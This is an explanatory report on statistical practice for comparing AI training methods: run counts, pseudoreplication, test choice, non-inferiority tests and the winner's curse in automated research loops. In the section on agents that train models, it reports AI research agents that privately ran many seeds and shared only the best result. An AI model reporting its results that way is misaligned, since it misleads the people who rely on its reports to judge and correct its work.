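Many teams won't be able to afford the runs they need. Hickey and colleagues suggest that they instead calculate the smallest effect they could detect with the number they can afford. With a t-test and 80% power, three runs per arm can detect an effect of about 3.1σ, five can detect 2σ, ten 1.3σ and twenty 0.9σ. If σ is 5 points, five runs per arm are enough to detect a 10-point effect but too few for a 3-point one.

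Mathieu and colleagues surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at a major 2022 conference. Of the 18 that included a standard set of simulated robot tasks, 11 used only three to five runs. So few runs can be adequate only for effects of about two to three standard deviations or more.

**Smaller models.** If the cost of a run is proportional to the number of parameters, 44 runs of a 1-billion-parameter model cost about as much as five or six runs of an 8-billion-parameter one. The team can test the method thoroughly on the small model, then check with a few runs that the effect is still there in the large one. They shouldn't use the small model's σ to plan the large runs, because in Jordan's experiments the larger of two language models had almost ten times as much training noise as the smaller one. Thorough testing on the small model also supports a claim about that model only.

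**Less noisy outcomes.** More test items help when evaluation noise makes up much of σ. In the earlier example, the method's models carry out 24% of harmful requests, with 3 points of training noise. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes 32 runs per arm with 200 fresh items per run, or 19 with 1,000 items. Adding more items can't reduce the number below 16. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the interval for a single model nine times narrower but left the standard deviation between seeds almost unchanged.

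Changing how the models are trained can reduce the rest of σ. In one of Verma's comparisons, models trained with a compressed 4-bit number format varied about a third as much between seeds as models trained with a more precise format. This cut the requirement from 56 runs to about seven. The requirement falls that far only if both arms use the 4-bit format. If one arm keeps the original σ, it falls only to about 31. Changing the format also means testing the methods under different conditions, which matters here because Verma had to withdraw the claim that the 4-bit format preserved quality.

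**More tasks.** Scoring each trained model on several tests takes much less compute than retraining it. The earlier formula for averaging correlated runs also applies to tests. If four tests have the same σ and the effect is equally large on each, a comparison that needed 44 runs per arm needs 18 when the correlation between test scores is 0.2, but 38 when it is 0.8. Several refusal tests may well be this strongly correlated, since one shift in a model's readiness to refuse would change all the scores.

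A team can also train on many tasks, with one run of each method per task. This takes about as many runs as using a single task, and it supports a broader claim. Suppose σ is 5 points, the average effect is 3 points, and the effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 2 points. The team needs about 48 tasks, compared with 44 runs of each method on a single task. The tasks' scores must be on comparable scales. Mathieu and colleagues warn that they know of no sound statistical guarantee for the common practice of running two algorithms a few times per game and counting the games where one beats the other.

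**Matched seeds.** If each run of the new method shares a seed with a run of the old one, the team can analyse the differences within pairs. *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* gives the variance of a difference between two scores with correlation r as 2(1 − r)σ². A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed, while a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged.

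As the image-question comparison in the opening section suggested, using the same seed number in both arms doesn't guarantee a correlation. Pairs are more likely to be correlated if they share something that affects them throughout training, such as the same midtrained parent or the same sample of training data. Pairing also leaves the test with less information for estimating the variation, so with five pairs, the correlation has to be about 0.3 before the confidence interval is narrower than it would be without pairing. A small pilot can't establish whether the correlation is that high, because even if five pairs show none, the 95% interval for the true value extends from −0.88 to 0.88.

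A team can reuse existing runs of the old method, because the two methods don't need equal numbers of runs. With 40 comparable runs of the old method, 10 runs of the new one give about the same statistical power as 16 runs of each. The old runs have to use the same code, data and test as the new ones, or the comparison will mix the effect of the method with the effects of those differences. Teams can also pool their runs, which is one reason to publish every score.

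If the required number of runs is still too high, the team can make as many as its budget allows. Hickey and colleagues note that methodologists disagree about whether such underpowered studies are worthwhile. Supporters argue that later researchers can combine several small studies, but this works only if teams also publish the disappointing ones. A team that makes only three runs per arm should present the result as an estimate with a wide interval, and shouldn't treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that the methods are equally good.

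## Analyse the runs and read the result

Suppose a team trains five models with its old safety method (the baseline) and five with a new one, each with a different seed. It gives every model the same 1,000 harmful requests. The invented scores below are the percentages of requests each model carried out. The order within a row has no meaning.

| Method | Scores of the five runs | Average | Standard deviation |
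|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 22, 31, 18, 27, 24 | 24.4 | 4.9 |
| New | 15, 24, 12, 21, 19 | 18.2 | 4.8 |

The new method's average is 6.2 points lower. Whether that is convincing evidence depends mostly on what the team counts as one observation.

### Count runs, not answers

For a claim about the method, each run is one observation. The variances of the two rows are 24.3 and 22.7, so the standard error of the difference in means is √(24.3/5 + 22.7/5), or 3.07 points. Dividing the difference of 6.2 points by 3.07 gives a t-value of about 2.0. The p-value is about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval is −0.9 to 13.3 points.

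The team could also treat the 5,000 answers in each arm as independent. The standard error then shrinks to 0.82 points, the difference is 7.6 standard errors from zero, and the p-value is below one in a trillion.

The second calculation is wrong for a claim about the method because all 1,000 answers from one model are affected by the same random variation in its training. It puts the baseline's second run (31%) and third run (18%) 6.8 standard errors apart, although the same method produced both. If the two methods were identical and runs varied as much as they do here, this calculation would find a "significant" difference about 60% of the time. The 5,000 answers per arm carry about as much information as 355 independent ones.

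*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating anything else. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated its effect on intervals computed by resampling only the test items. When training noise was large, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the intervals narrowed but still didn't account for training noise.

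The team can count answers to address the narrower question of whether these five new models, taken together, carry out fewer requests of this kind than these five baseline models. Even then, it should pair the answers by request.

### Which test to use

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on simulated scores and on 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. They recommend Welch's t-test, used above, because it doesn't assume that scores vary equally in both arms. It was among the most robust tests when scores did not follow a bell curve, but it gave about 10% false positives when one arm's scores were strongly skewed. They suggest a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.01, when in doubt.

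A permutation test, which AdaStop uses, doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. With so few runs, the team can try every way of splitting the ten scores into two groups of five. Of the 252 splits, 26 give a difference of at least 6.2 points in either direction, so the p-value is 26/252, or 0.10.

The number of possible splits limits how small this p-value can be.

| Runs per arm | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p-value |
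|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, the result can't be significant at the 5% level even if every new model beats every baseline model by 50 points. Four runs per arm are enough for only one comparison. *LigHTS*, a biology paper with four samples per group, points out that correcting for two comparisons can push the smallest p-value above 0.05. The Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks of the scores, has the same limits.

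Reaching the smallest possible p-value also requires every run in one arm to score higher than every run in the other, so a low minimum doesn't mean the test has good power. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) corrects an earlier draft that had confused the two.

With many runs there are too many splits to try them all, so programs draw a random sample. The real split has to be counted in that sample. Otherwise the p-value can come out as zero, which *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows is invalid. With the 10,000 draws Nadaf used, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

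An exact permutation test is a useful check with four or more runs per arm. Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs because theirs gave too many false positives, but the fault was probably in their implementation. It sometimes gave significant results with two runs per arm, where an exact test can't give a p-value below one third.

The bootstrap is riskier. It draws five scores at random from each row, allowing repeats, records the difference between the averages, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those differences form the interval. For the ten runs, the interval extends from roughly 1 to 11.5 points, which excludes zero, so a team using it would claim an improvement. Knopov and Shvai explain that the interval is too narrow because resampling n scores shrinks the estimated variance of their average by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The bootstrap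 also doesn't account for how poorly five runs measure the spread. With five runs per arm, about 12% of comparisons between identical methods would come out significant. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs.

A mixed-effects model uses every answer without treating them all as independent. It describes each answer as the sum of a method effect, a deviation shared by all answers from one run, a deviation shared by all answers to one request, and leftover noise. When every trained model answers the same requests, as here, it gives nearly the same result as the t-test on run averages. The mixed-effects model is more useful when some runs have missing answers, when several runs start from the same midtrained model, or when the team wants to know whether the gain depends on the kind of request.

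Leaving out the term for runs repeats the original mistake. The example in lecture slides by Riezler and Hagmann has a term for each test sentence but none for each trained model, so a team that used it to analyse the ten runs would again get a tiny p-value.

The t-test on run averages is a good default, and the team should commit to it before seeing the scores. Otherwise the team could switch to the bootstrap because that method gives the answer they wanted.

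The p-value here is 0.08. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) advises against sorting results into significant and not significant, and recommends reporting an interval. In this case the interval includes everything from no improvement to a 13-point improvement. The best single estimate is still 6.2 points, and the result is a good reason to make more runs.

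Calling a non-significant difference a real effect that only lacked data overstates the evidence. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) found no significant differences with five seeds per method, but describes gaps of 0.83 to 0.89 standard deviations as suggesting a real pattern. With five seeds each, two identical methods would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

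### When pairing by seed helps

The two scores in each of the five columns differ by 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5 points. If the two runs in each column had shared a seed by design, the team could analyse these differences directly. The mean difference would then have a standard error of only 0.37 points, giving an interval from 5.2 to 7.2 and a p-value of about 0.0001.

But the team can't pair the scores, because the ten runs used ten different seeds and pairs have to be chosen before the results are known. The columns agree only because of the order the scores are listed in, and sorting both rows can produce such agreement.

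Even with genuine pairs, that p-value would depend heavily on the assumption that the differences follow a normal distribution. A paired permutation test doesn't need that assumption, because it flips the sign of each difference instead. But five pairs allow only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test needs at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

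Pairing helps when the shared seed moves both scores in the same direction. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two tax policies in a simulated economy, where the seed fixed both the starting conditions and later random events. Across 22 seeds, outcomes under the two policies had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, the estimated change in a standard measure of wealth inequality was −0.039, with an interval of −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing and −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing.

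A shared seed may do much less in model training. In Knopov and Shvai's study of image models, when two models trained with different methods scored the same images, their scores had a correlation of 0.878 if the models shared a seed and 0.876 if they didn't. The comparison used only four models, but it gives no sign that sharing a seed mattered.

With only five pairs and zero correlation, pairing makes the interval about 20% wider than an unpaired test would, because the paired test has less information about the variation. A negative correlation makes it wider still. Sharma, however, describes pairing with zero correlation as having no downside.

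### Averages over many tasks

Teams often test methods on many tasks, and one unusual task can dominate the average. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and showed how unstable the usual summaries are. Reliably estimating the median game's score, the field's customary summary, took 50 to 100 runs per game, while published studies mostly used three to five.

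They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from every run and task, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. Extreme scores have little influence on it, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement. They compute a confidence interval by resampling runs separately within each task. This bootstrap is much safer than one on a single test because it pools tasks. It worked well with about ten or more runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

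The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for safety, because it discards the worst-scoring quarter of runs, which may contain the ones in which the method failed. If one model in ten refuses nothing, the interquartile mean will barely change. A team that uses it should also report the worst run and the number of failures. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profile also helps, because it includes every run and plots the share that score above each possible threshold.

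### Unfair comparisons

More runs can't fix a biased comparison. If the team spent weeks tuning the new method but ran the baseline with default settings, the gap will be real and appear with every seed, and extra runs will only make the p-value smaller.

Riezler and Hagmann describe a machine translation system fine-tuned on either human corrections or error markings. With three seeds at fixed settings, both versions beat the baseline on very long sentences, with p-values of 0.0003 or less. When the comparison covered 768 models per version, with varied learning rates and dropout (random switching-off of connections during training), no difference was significant. The result therefore depended on the settings, although the gain may still be real, since the 768 models included many with poor settings that nobody would use. The baseline and the new method need the same search over settings,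 with the same number of attempts.

The methods being compared should also use the same amount of data and compute. A method that trains on more examples, takes more steps or samples more answers per request may score higher for that reason alone. If the extra data or compute is part of the method, the fair comparison is with a baseline that uses the same amount in some other way.

Dropping failed runs can change the verdict by itself. If the team drops the new method's worst run, at 24%, because it "didn't converge", the difference grows from 6.2 to 7.7 points and the p-value falls from 0.08 to 0.04. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) keeps all three seeds in its main analysis, although leaving one out would have turned a 7.3-point loss into a 1.6-point gain. Verma describes the field's published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Training that diverges is part of how the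 method performs, but a team may exclude a run for a reason unrelated to its score, such as a power cut, if it applies the same rule to both arms and reports the exclusion.

Choosing the best checkpoint (a saved version of a model from partway through training) by its score on the test itself also makes a method look better than it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently by 1.3 points, about the evaluation noise with 1,000 requests, the lowest score will be about 2 points below the average. Agarwal and colleagues found a case where this practice reversed a ranking. The published scores for an algorithm called CURL were maximums over training, while those for DER, an older algorithm, came from the end of training. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

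The remedy is to use the last checkpoint in both arms, or to choose checkpoints on separate validation data by a rule fixed in advance. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), which compares ways of training image classifiers, uses such a rule in its final comparison. It also leaves out the seeds used during development and reports when the best setting was at the edge of the range searched, since a better one may lie just outside.

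### "No significant loss of capability"

Papers on safety methods often add that the new method caused no significant loss of capability. With few runs, this is weak evidence, because a noisy experiment will usually miss a real loss.

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new method with its baselines in one noisy environment and found no significant difference with five seeds. A simulation then showed that five seeds gave only a 33% chance of detecting a difference when a baseline's worst case was 1.5 times as bad as the new method's. With fifteen seeds, the difference from every baseline was significant (p < 0.002).

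Suppose the ten models also take a coding test. The new method averages 1 point lower, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The p-value is 0.52, so the loss is far from statistically significant. But the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5, and a 4.5-point loss might matter a great deal to a developer.

The useful test here is a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the true loss is smaller than a margin. The team sets this margin, the largest loss it would accept, before seeing the data. To pass at the 5% level, the lower end of the 90% interval must be above minus the margin. In the coding example, the lower end is −3.8 points, so the new method passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 3. This is why the team can't choose the margin afterwards. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin, so the whole 90% interval must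 lie between minus the margin and plus the margin.

Medical researchers use the same procedure when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial that tested lower antibiotic doses for children with pneumonia, using a margin of 8 percentage points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The lower dose passed because the whole interval was within the margin.

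*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) applies an equivalence test to alignment training, using a model trained on preferred and rejected answers with eight seeds and a margin of 5 points in either direction. The results differed between tasks in ways that a single statement about "capability" would have hidden. Accuracy at extracting information fell by 0.55 points, and the test established equivalence. Accuracy on a task with JSON, a structured data format, fell by 3.5 points, but the interval reached −5.3, so the test did not establish equivalence. Accuracy on a routing task fell by 30 points.

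Showing that a loss is smaller than the margin takes about as many runs as detecting a loss the size of the margin. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison with two runs per method, where the measured difference was 0.006 and the margin was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test had failed to establish equivalence (p = 0.33). They estimated that the test had only about a 3% chance of succeeding, and that 12 runs per method would have been needed even if the methods were identical.

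### When one run is enough

One run of a new method can show that it works if the effect is many times larger than the noise the team has measured on comparable runs. Comparable runs use the same base model, the same kind and amount of training, and the same test.

A single run of the new method can be compared with the five baseline runs in the example if the new method's runs vary as much as the baseline's. The standard error of the difference between the new run and the average of m baseline runs is then s√(1 + 1/m), where s is the baseline's standard deviation. With five runs and an s of 4.9, that is 5.4 points. To be significant, the new run has to be at least 15 points below the baseline average, at 9.4% or less. Ten baseline runs with the same spread would raise the limit to 12.7%. So one new model that carries out 2% of requests is good evidence of an improvement, but one that carries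 out 15% is not.

Running the baseline many times can therefore be a sensible way to screen expensive methods for very large effects. One run of the method could reveal an effect like the 30-point loss on the routing task.

Such a result still leaves much unknown. At 2%, the measured improvement is 22.4 points, but the interval extends down to about 7. The team has also assumed the new method's σ rather than measured it, and some methods are much less stable than their baselines. As the earlier failure-rate calculation shows, a method that fails most of the time can still produce one good run. The analysis also holds only if this was the team's only run, since the best of many runs is likely to look unusual by luck.

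### Why significant results from few runs are too large

A small experiment reaches significance mainly when luck has enlarged the measured difference. The table shows how much luck adds with five runs per arm. The power figures come from the simulations by Colas and colleagues. The last column shows the average measured difference when a t-test finds a significant improvement, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

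| True effect | Power | Average measured effect when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 9% | 1.5σ |
| 1σ | 27% | 1.7σ |
| 2σ | 77% | 2.2σ |

An effect of half a standard deviation looks three times its true size, while one of two standard deviations looks only about 10% too large. The effects in the first two rows are also hard to tell apart. If σ is 5 points, true gains of 2.5 and 5 points both typically appear as gains of about 8 points when the result is significant.

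The exaggeration appears whenever people publish or act on a result because it was significant, even if the researchers were honest and didn't search through many ideas. The best correction is to train both methods again with fresh seeds and estimate the effect from those runs alone, whether or not the new result is significant. Until then, a developer estimating how much protection a method offers should plan for less than the published gain, and for much less if the gain came from three or five runs and was barely significant.

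## How trying many ideas produces false discoveries

An automated research pipeline can compare hundreds of new methods with the same baseline. Even if every comparison is fair, some methods that are no better than the baseline will score higher by luck, and the pipeline will keep them along with the real improvements.

Most such pipelines repeat a loop. An agent proposes a change to a training method, trains one model with it, and scores that model on a selection set, the test items used to decide which changes to keep. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it returns to the previous version and tries another change.

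Autoresearch, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, works this way. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics saw it as a rediscovery of AutoML, the older practice of automatically searching for good model designs and settings. AutoML mostly varies designs at random or by imitating evolution, whereas an AI agent can read papers and form hypotheses, but both methods can select changes that scored well only by chance.

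These loops can be long. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents ran 1,197 trials in the main experiments and 600 more as controls, and no human chose the proposals. Some of the gains such loops keep are plainly due to luck. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a user noticed that the last change Autoresearch had kept as an improvement was switching the random seed from 42 to 137.

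### Most ideas do not work

Suppose a pipeline tests 200 ideas, of which 10 really work. Each test has 80% power, and 5% of worthless ideas pass it. On average, 8 of the 10 real improvements pass, but so do 9.5 of the 190 worthless ideas. More than half of the ideas that pass are therefore false discoveries, which are reported as improvements but have no real benefit. With 20% power, only 2 real improvements pass on average, along with the same 9.5 worthless ideas, so over four fifths of the ideas that pass are false discoveries.

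If a share p of the ideas work and a share α of the worthless ones pass, the false share is roughly

(1 − p)α / [(1 − p)α + p × power].

| Ideas that work | False share of finds, 80% power | False share of finds, 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 6% | 20% |
| 50 of 200 | 16% | 43% |
| 10 of 200 | 54% | 83% |
| 2 of 200 | 86% | 96% |

The same 5% threshold can give mostly true or mostly false results, depending on how good the ideas were. A two-sided test at the 5% level does somewhat better than the table suggests, because half of its false positives look like harm and would be discarded. In the example with 10 working ideas, the false share would be 37% at 80% power and 70% at 20% power.

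Keeping every idea that scores higher than the baseline is much less strict than either test. If the pipeline compared each idea with a fresh run of the baseline, about half of the 190 worthless ideas would score higher by luck.

### The best score is partly luck

When a pipeline reports only its best idea, the score usually overstates how good that idea is, because the highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to an idea that was lucky. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. The table shows the expected best score when every idea is worthless, each gets one run, and the scores follow a bell curve around a baseline average that the team knows precisely.

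| Worthless ideas tried | Expected best score, in standard deviations | Apparent gain if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

An 8-point gain would be larger than the gain claimed in the report's opening example, yet here it appears without any real improvement. Most of the bias appears within the first few dozen ideas, so a team that tried 50 is not much safer than one that tried 1,000.

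A real improvement is easily missed among many ideas that do nothing. If one of the 150 ideas had a true gain of 3 points and the rest had none, that idea would get the best score only about 6% of the time. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examined, almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline, so the score was not enough to choose among them.

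Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply a standard correction to this problem. In its simplest form,

expected true gain = μ + h² × (measured gain − μ), with h² = s²/(s² + e²).

μ is the average true effect of the ideas the pipeline proposes, s is the standard deviation of their true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the noise in one measured gain. h² is the share of the variation in measured gains that comes from real differences between ideas. The formula multiplies an idea's measured lead over the average idea by h² to estimate its true lead. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

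Suppose the ideas' true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Then h² is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and an idea that measured 8 points better is probably only 0.8 points better. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, h² would be 0.5 and the expected gain would be 4 points. A top score is therefore more believable when the ideas differ greatly in quality.

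The average effect of the proposed ideas, μ, also matters. If the proposals lower the score by 2 points on average, with s still at 1 and e at 3, an idea that measured 8 points better probably makes the model about 1 point worse. The measured gain would have to exceed −μe²/s², here 18 points, for the expected effect to be an improvement.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops where Qwen language models improve their own instructions. The models sorted questions by the type of answer needed (TREC), sorted bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77), or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these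 on the selection set and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction.

In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 held-out items that were not used to choose between versions. This gave an unusually direct measurement of how often a rewrite is a real improvement. The first rewrite of the starting instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite made performance worse.

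The formula predicted the winner's curse fairly well. When the winner of a round was chosen using 16 items, its true lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. Across nine settings and several sizes of selection set, the formula's predictions of this share were off by about 6 percentage points on average.

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses before the first run of the main experiment. They used four combinations of model and task, eight seeds for each version of the loop, and a new set of 600 held-out items. The examples of mistakes now came from a separate pool, so that a larger selection set improved only the scoring. The table gives the results for loops that kept any change that scored better. "Overstatement" is the final instruction's selection-set score minus its held-out accuracy.

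| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction in error was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also had the clearest case of false improvement, with the selection-set score rising by 12.5 points with 16 items while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

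The evidence for the other hypotheses was weaker. Larger selection sets produced better instructions on TREC but no detectable improvement on GSM8K. In the exploratory runs, small selection sets had seemed to make the models worse on Banking77, but that result came from three seeds, was not significant, and did not replicate.

Hu and Tang had also expected stricter acceptance rules to help. They tested three with 16 items, and none did better than keeping the best score over whole runs.

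- The first rule demanded a statistically significant improvement. It kept only three changes in 16 runs on TREC, where the simple rule kept 41, and ended 7.4 points behind with the smaller model and 12.3 behind with the larger one.
- A second rule chose the winner on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. Pooled over all four settings, it ended 1.6 points behind (p = 0.19).
- The third rule used the shrinkage formula, with μ and s taken from earlier runs. It ended 2.1 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead.

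The problem also occurred when a newer, larger model with 4 billion parameters started from a competent instruction. In its first four loops with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0.

Hu and Tang found the same bias in GEPA and MIPROv2, two existing prompt optimisers, which are programs that search for better instructions. With 16 validation items, the scores GEPA uses to choose instructions indicated a 38.8-point gain on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and an 18.8-point gain on Banking77 when the real gain was 1.2. The scores MIPROv2 uses indicated a 5-point gain on Banking77, but the instructions it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them.

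None of these loops retrained a model, and almost all the noise came from the choice of test items, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much training noise distorts a pipeline's results. The formula still applies to training noise because it holds for noise from any source. For a pipeline that trains one model per idea and compares it with a well-measured baseline, e² is the training variance plus the evaluation variance.

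Training luck is also harder to expose than luck in the choice of test items. The team can remove the latter by scoring the same model on held-out items, but a lucky run may keep its lead until someone trains the method again.

### When later ideas meet earlier luck

Most pipelines score every idea on the same selection set and keep the best score. If luck raised that score, every later idea is compared with an inflated baseline.

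Suppose a pipeline scores its baseline once, then tries 150 ideas that have no effect, training each once with independent noise. If it keeps every idea that beats the best score so far, it will keep four or five on average. About two of these will be among the first ten ideas, and the rest will come less and less often. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will rise by about 8 points, and a chart of it will look like real progress with diminishing returns.

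The inflated record then blocks good ideas, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in. If the record stands 8 points above the baseline's true average, an idea that truly improves on the baseline by 3 points has only about a 5% chance of beating the record in a single run.

Inherited luck can also help a later idea. A small edit to an instruction leaves most answers unchanged, so the new version keeps much of the old version's luck with the test items and can add some of its own. In Hu and Tang's main experiment with 16 items, the current instruction's overstatement exceeded the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after round ten. Their data also fit lock-in, since changes kept after the first success overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 points the formula implied for fresh items. Hu and Tang did not isolate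 the cause, and in a small trial, drawing new items every round did not improve the final result.

A large selection set removes most of the luck that comes from test items. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude-based agents develop models for eight tasks, sometimes over several hundred attempts. The selection sets for the five classification tasks had 5,000 to 50,000 items. Selection and held-out scores stayed close throughout. When the agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the record, the gap between the two scores on these tasks was 0.0 to 1.9 points.

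Bertran and colleagues argue that this happens because successful methods are simple. A method that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about individual test items. They gave fresh agents the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the new models matched the original at 38 of 41 checkpoints. When they gave agents direct access to the selection data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents often overfitted, and fresh agents given short descriptions could not reproduce the false gains.

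The fresh agents trained new models, so the result also suggests that the large gains were not just lucky runs. It can't rule out luck for smaller gains, because Bertran and colleagues counted a match if the new score was at most 5% worse in relative terms. A model with 85.5% accuracy would match one with 90%, and many claimed alignment gains are smaller than that difference.

### Agents that train models

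*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six research agents 100 steps each to improve the code for 18 machine learning tasks, on topics such as privacy, fairness and robustness. The agents saw only validation scores, and a separate test set measured the final result. On a scale from the worst to the best possible score, the average test gain was between 0.13 and 0.19, depending on the agent. The average gap between validation and test gains was 0.025 to 0.045, or 13% to 30% of the test gain. *FML-bench* counts gaps in either direction, so some of the average gap comes from models that did better on the test set than on the validation set.

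Validation scores are less reliable for choosing between two solutions. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), the solution with the better validation score also did better on the test set 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that enter machine learning competitions. It cites an earlier finding that the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted the solution with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. This gain is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because the solution with the best test score also owes some of its lead to luck.

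Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that agents' results got worse during long searches mainly because of unreliable scoring, rather than the overfitting that earlier researchers had blamed. When agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, lucky splits and bugs in the scoring code misdirected the search. The agents' average position on competition leaderboards was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. With fixed, hidden scoring data, it rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th. Choosing the final solution on data that the search had already used worked almost as well as choosing it on unseen data, so the agents had probably not overfitted much.

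None of these comparisons isolates training noise, since a validation score and a test score usually come from the same trained model. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of noise in models that train on their own answers. They tested an untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, and it appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. They then trained one method with three seeds. The number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53, so whether the method appeared to add more ability than it destroyed depended on the seed. A single seed would also have led them to conclude that this method did less damage than a rival. In a separate check, a safety test with too few items falsely suggested a 10-point drop in refusals.

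Agents can also exploit luck deliberately. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes agents that privately ran many seeds of a method and shared only the best result. An outsider often could not detect this. Of the 24 automated research systems surveyed in *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

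### Why a search can tolerate false leads

During a search, a pipeline can keep some worthless changes, because each one usually wastes only the time spent on it. A rule strict enough to exclude all of them will also reject most real improvements when each idea gets only one run, as the significance rule did in Hu and Tang's experiment.

The simple loop can make real progress even when it keeps some harmful changes. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the loops with 16 items kept 69 changes. Of these, 19 lowered held-out accuracy, but the loops still ended about 14 points ahead on TREC. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark, Autoresearch, which keeps any change that improves the validation score, had an average test gain of 0.192, almost the same as the 0.193 of the best and most elaborate agent.

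Scoring each candidate on fewer items makes the scores noisier, but it also lets a search try more candidates. When Hu and Tang gave GEPA a fixed number of evaluations, it could examine 91 candidates with 16 validation items but only 9 with 256. The real gains were about equal, although the scores from the smaller set were far more misleading.

In *MedForge-RSI*, Chen and Feng (2026) found that acceptance testing helped more than any other part of their system, which seems to conflict with Hu and Tang's result. The system detects faked medical images and improves itself by writing notes and analysis tools, without retraining. But its test was lenient, since a change could pass even if it led to one fewer correct answer per 100 validation images. Hu and Tang compared strict rules with a simple one, so both results are consistent with using a loose filter during the search.

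Chen and Feng also found that the best result of a single run often failed to replicate with different training data. Their headline result comes from the best of 49 configurations, but it is more reliable than those failures suggest because accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% in a final evaluation on 4,000 held-out images.

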